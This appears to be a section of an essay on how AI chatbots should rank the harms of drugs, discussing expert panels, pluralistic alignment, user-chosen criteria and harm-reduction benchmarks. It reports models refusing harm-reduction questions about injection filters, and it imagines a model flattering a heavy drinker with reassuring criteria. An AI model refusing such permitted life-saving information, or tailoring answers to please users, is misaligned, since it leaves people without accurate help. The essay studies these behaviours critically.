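The developers' documents don't specify the weights, so someone still has to choose them. One option is to follow the expert panels. Their members spent a day or more assessing evidence that few chatbot users would read, and a model that reports their ranking at least doesn't make up its own weights.

But the experts disagree, with the British panel ranking alcohol first and the American panel ranking fentanyl first. Even if they all agreed, expertise in pharmacology or addiction does not give anyone special authority to decide how much crime matters compared with illness.

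A defender of the experts could reply that a model should follow them on the facts and on the comparisons where panels agree. The British, American and Canadian panels all ranked alcohol above cannabis, so a model could report that as a shared finding and describe first place as disputed. This is reasonable, but the model would then no longer be following a single expert ranking.

A second view is that the model should present the range of reasonable opinions. Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of views that a society considers acceptable. They distinguish it from steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request, and from distributional pluralism, in which the mix of a model's answers matches the mix of opinions in a population. The example with separate rankings comes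 close to Overton pluralism.

Distributional pluralism would conflict with repeat consistency. If 60% of a population thought heroin was the most harmful drug and 40% thought alcohol was, a distributionally pluralist model would name heroin in 60% of conversations and alcohol in the rest. That might help a researcher simulating a survey, but not an individual user, who would see one opinion and couldn't tell how many people shared it.

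Presenting a range of opinions requires someone to decide which ones are reasonable. Including every view may give a factual error the same standing as a difference in values. But leaving some out is itself a value judgement, and it is harder for readers to see than a published set of weights.

Separating facts from priorities deals with part of this problem. Someone who ranks cannabis as more harmful than heroin because they think cannabis often causes fatal overdoses is mistaken, and a model can leave that argument out. Caring more about violence than about overdoses is a priority and involves no factual mistake. Some cases will still be unclear, such as how much to count harms that exist only because a drug is illegal. But users can question a ranking more easily if the model states which harms it counted.

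The model's remaining option is to use the user's own criteria, which suits personal decisions. The British panel's ranking is little help to someone who cares only about their own risk, since it puts alcohol first largely because of harm to others.

The danger is that the model flatters people. A heavy drinker could ask for a ranking based only on overdose deaths per user, find alcohol below heroin and feel reassured. The model could also choose criteria that suit the user without being asked, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations about drinking.

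However, a model can adopt a user's priorities without adopting their mistakes. It can give the drinker the requested ranking and add that it leaves out liver disease, dependence and harm to others. The objectivity default in OpenAI's Spec would also rule out choosing criteria to please the user. The model can still legitimately use memory. If it knows that a user has liver disease, it should mention that alcohol is especially dangerous for them. It should also say that it has taken the illness into account, so that the user doesn't mistake personal advice for a general ranking.

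These approaches work better together than alone. The model could take its facts from the evidence and use any priorities the user has stated. If the user hasn't stated any, it could show how the ranking changes with the weight given to each kind of harm.

### Harm reduction, and "safer" heard as "safe"

The case for giving people an accurate comparison comes largely from harm reduction, a public health approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Many people will take drugs whatever a chatbot tells them, and some would choose a less dangerous drug if they knew which one it was. The Petrie-Flom Center points out that US federal law does not stop doctors from counselling patients about illegal drugs they may not prescribe. It proposes a comparable standard for AI, under which a model should not help people obtain illegal drugs but also should not withhold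 information that could save their lives.

This argument assumes that the information is accurate. In *HRIPBench*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions drawn from harm reduction sources. About three quarters were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. Six of the models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, answered about 88% of these correctly without being given any source material. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone who asked ten such questions would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Giving those six models relevant passages from the sources raised their scores to between 91% and 95%.

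Many of the errors may have been on the side of caution. If "yes" counted as the positive answer, as is usual, the published figures imply that nearly nine in ten of GPT-4.1's mistakes were wrong "no" answers. The models had more trouble with doses and with the risks of mixing drugs. The questions about mixing most resemble a drug ranking, because the model had to place each combination on a scale of risk. All these scores may be less reliable because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they tested, to extract most of the questions and answers from the sources.

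Choo and colleagues found much larger differences between models when they asked about filters for injecting crushed tablets. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% for the completeness of its answers, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. The refusals by DeepSeek and Llama partly explain their low scores, since 28 of the 60 points were for general information. Both still used sympathetic language, so a kind tone did not indicate a useful answer. Even ChatGPT-4o recommended one piece of equipment that the researchers considered harmful. The scorers knew which model had written each answer, and the test covered only one narrow topic.

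Apparently the same version of DeepSeek answered 97% of the questions in HRIPBench. The two studies differed in both topics and instructions. Wang and colleagues told the models that they were answering questions about harm reduction, whereas Choo and colleagues used the chatbots' default settings. Ordinary users are unlikely to add such an instruction, so benchmark scores may overstate how much help they get.

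Accurate information could still do damage if people hear "safer" as "safe". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drug does 10 units of harm to each user and another does 4. If a comparison leads 100 people to switch to the milder drug, it prevents 600 units of harm. If it also leads 150 people who took neither drug to start on the milder one, it causes 600 units, cancelling the benefit. Someone who switches may also end up worse off if they take the milder drug three times as often.

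Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot's drug ranking has either effect. Warnings are the usual precaution, and Gemini's output in the filter test included a reminder that no injection is "100% safe". But the Petrie-Flom Center reports that the share of AI answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. More disclaimers would not be enough, because people may remember only the warning, as with the nicotine answers discussed earlier. It would help more to state roughly how much the risks differ, what harm the lower-ranked drug can still do, and that taking neither drug is less risky than taking either.
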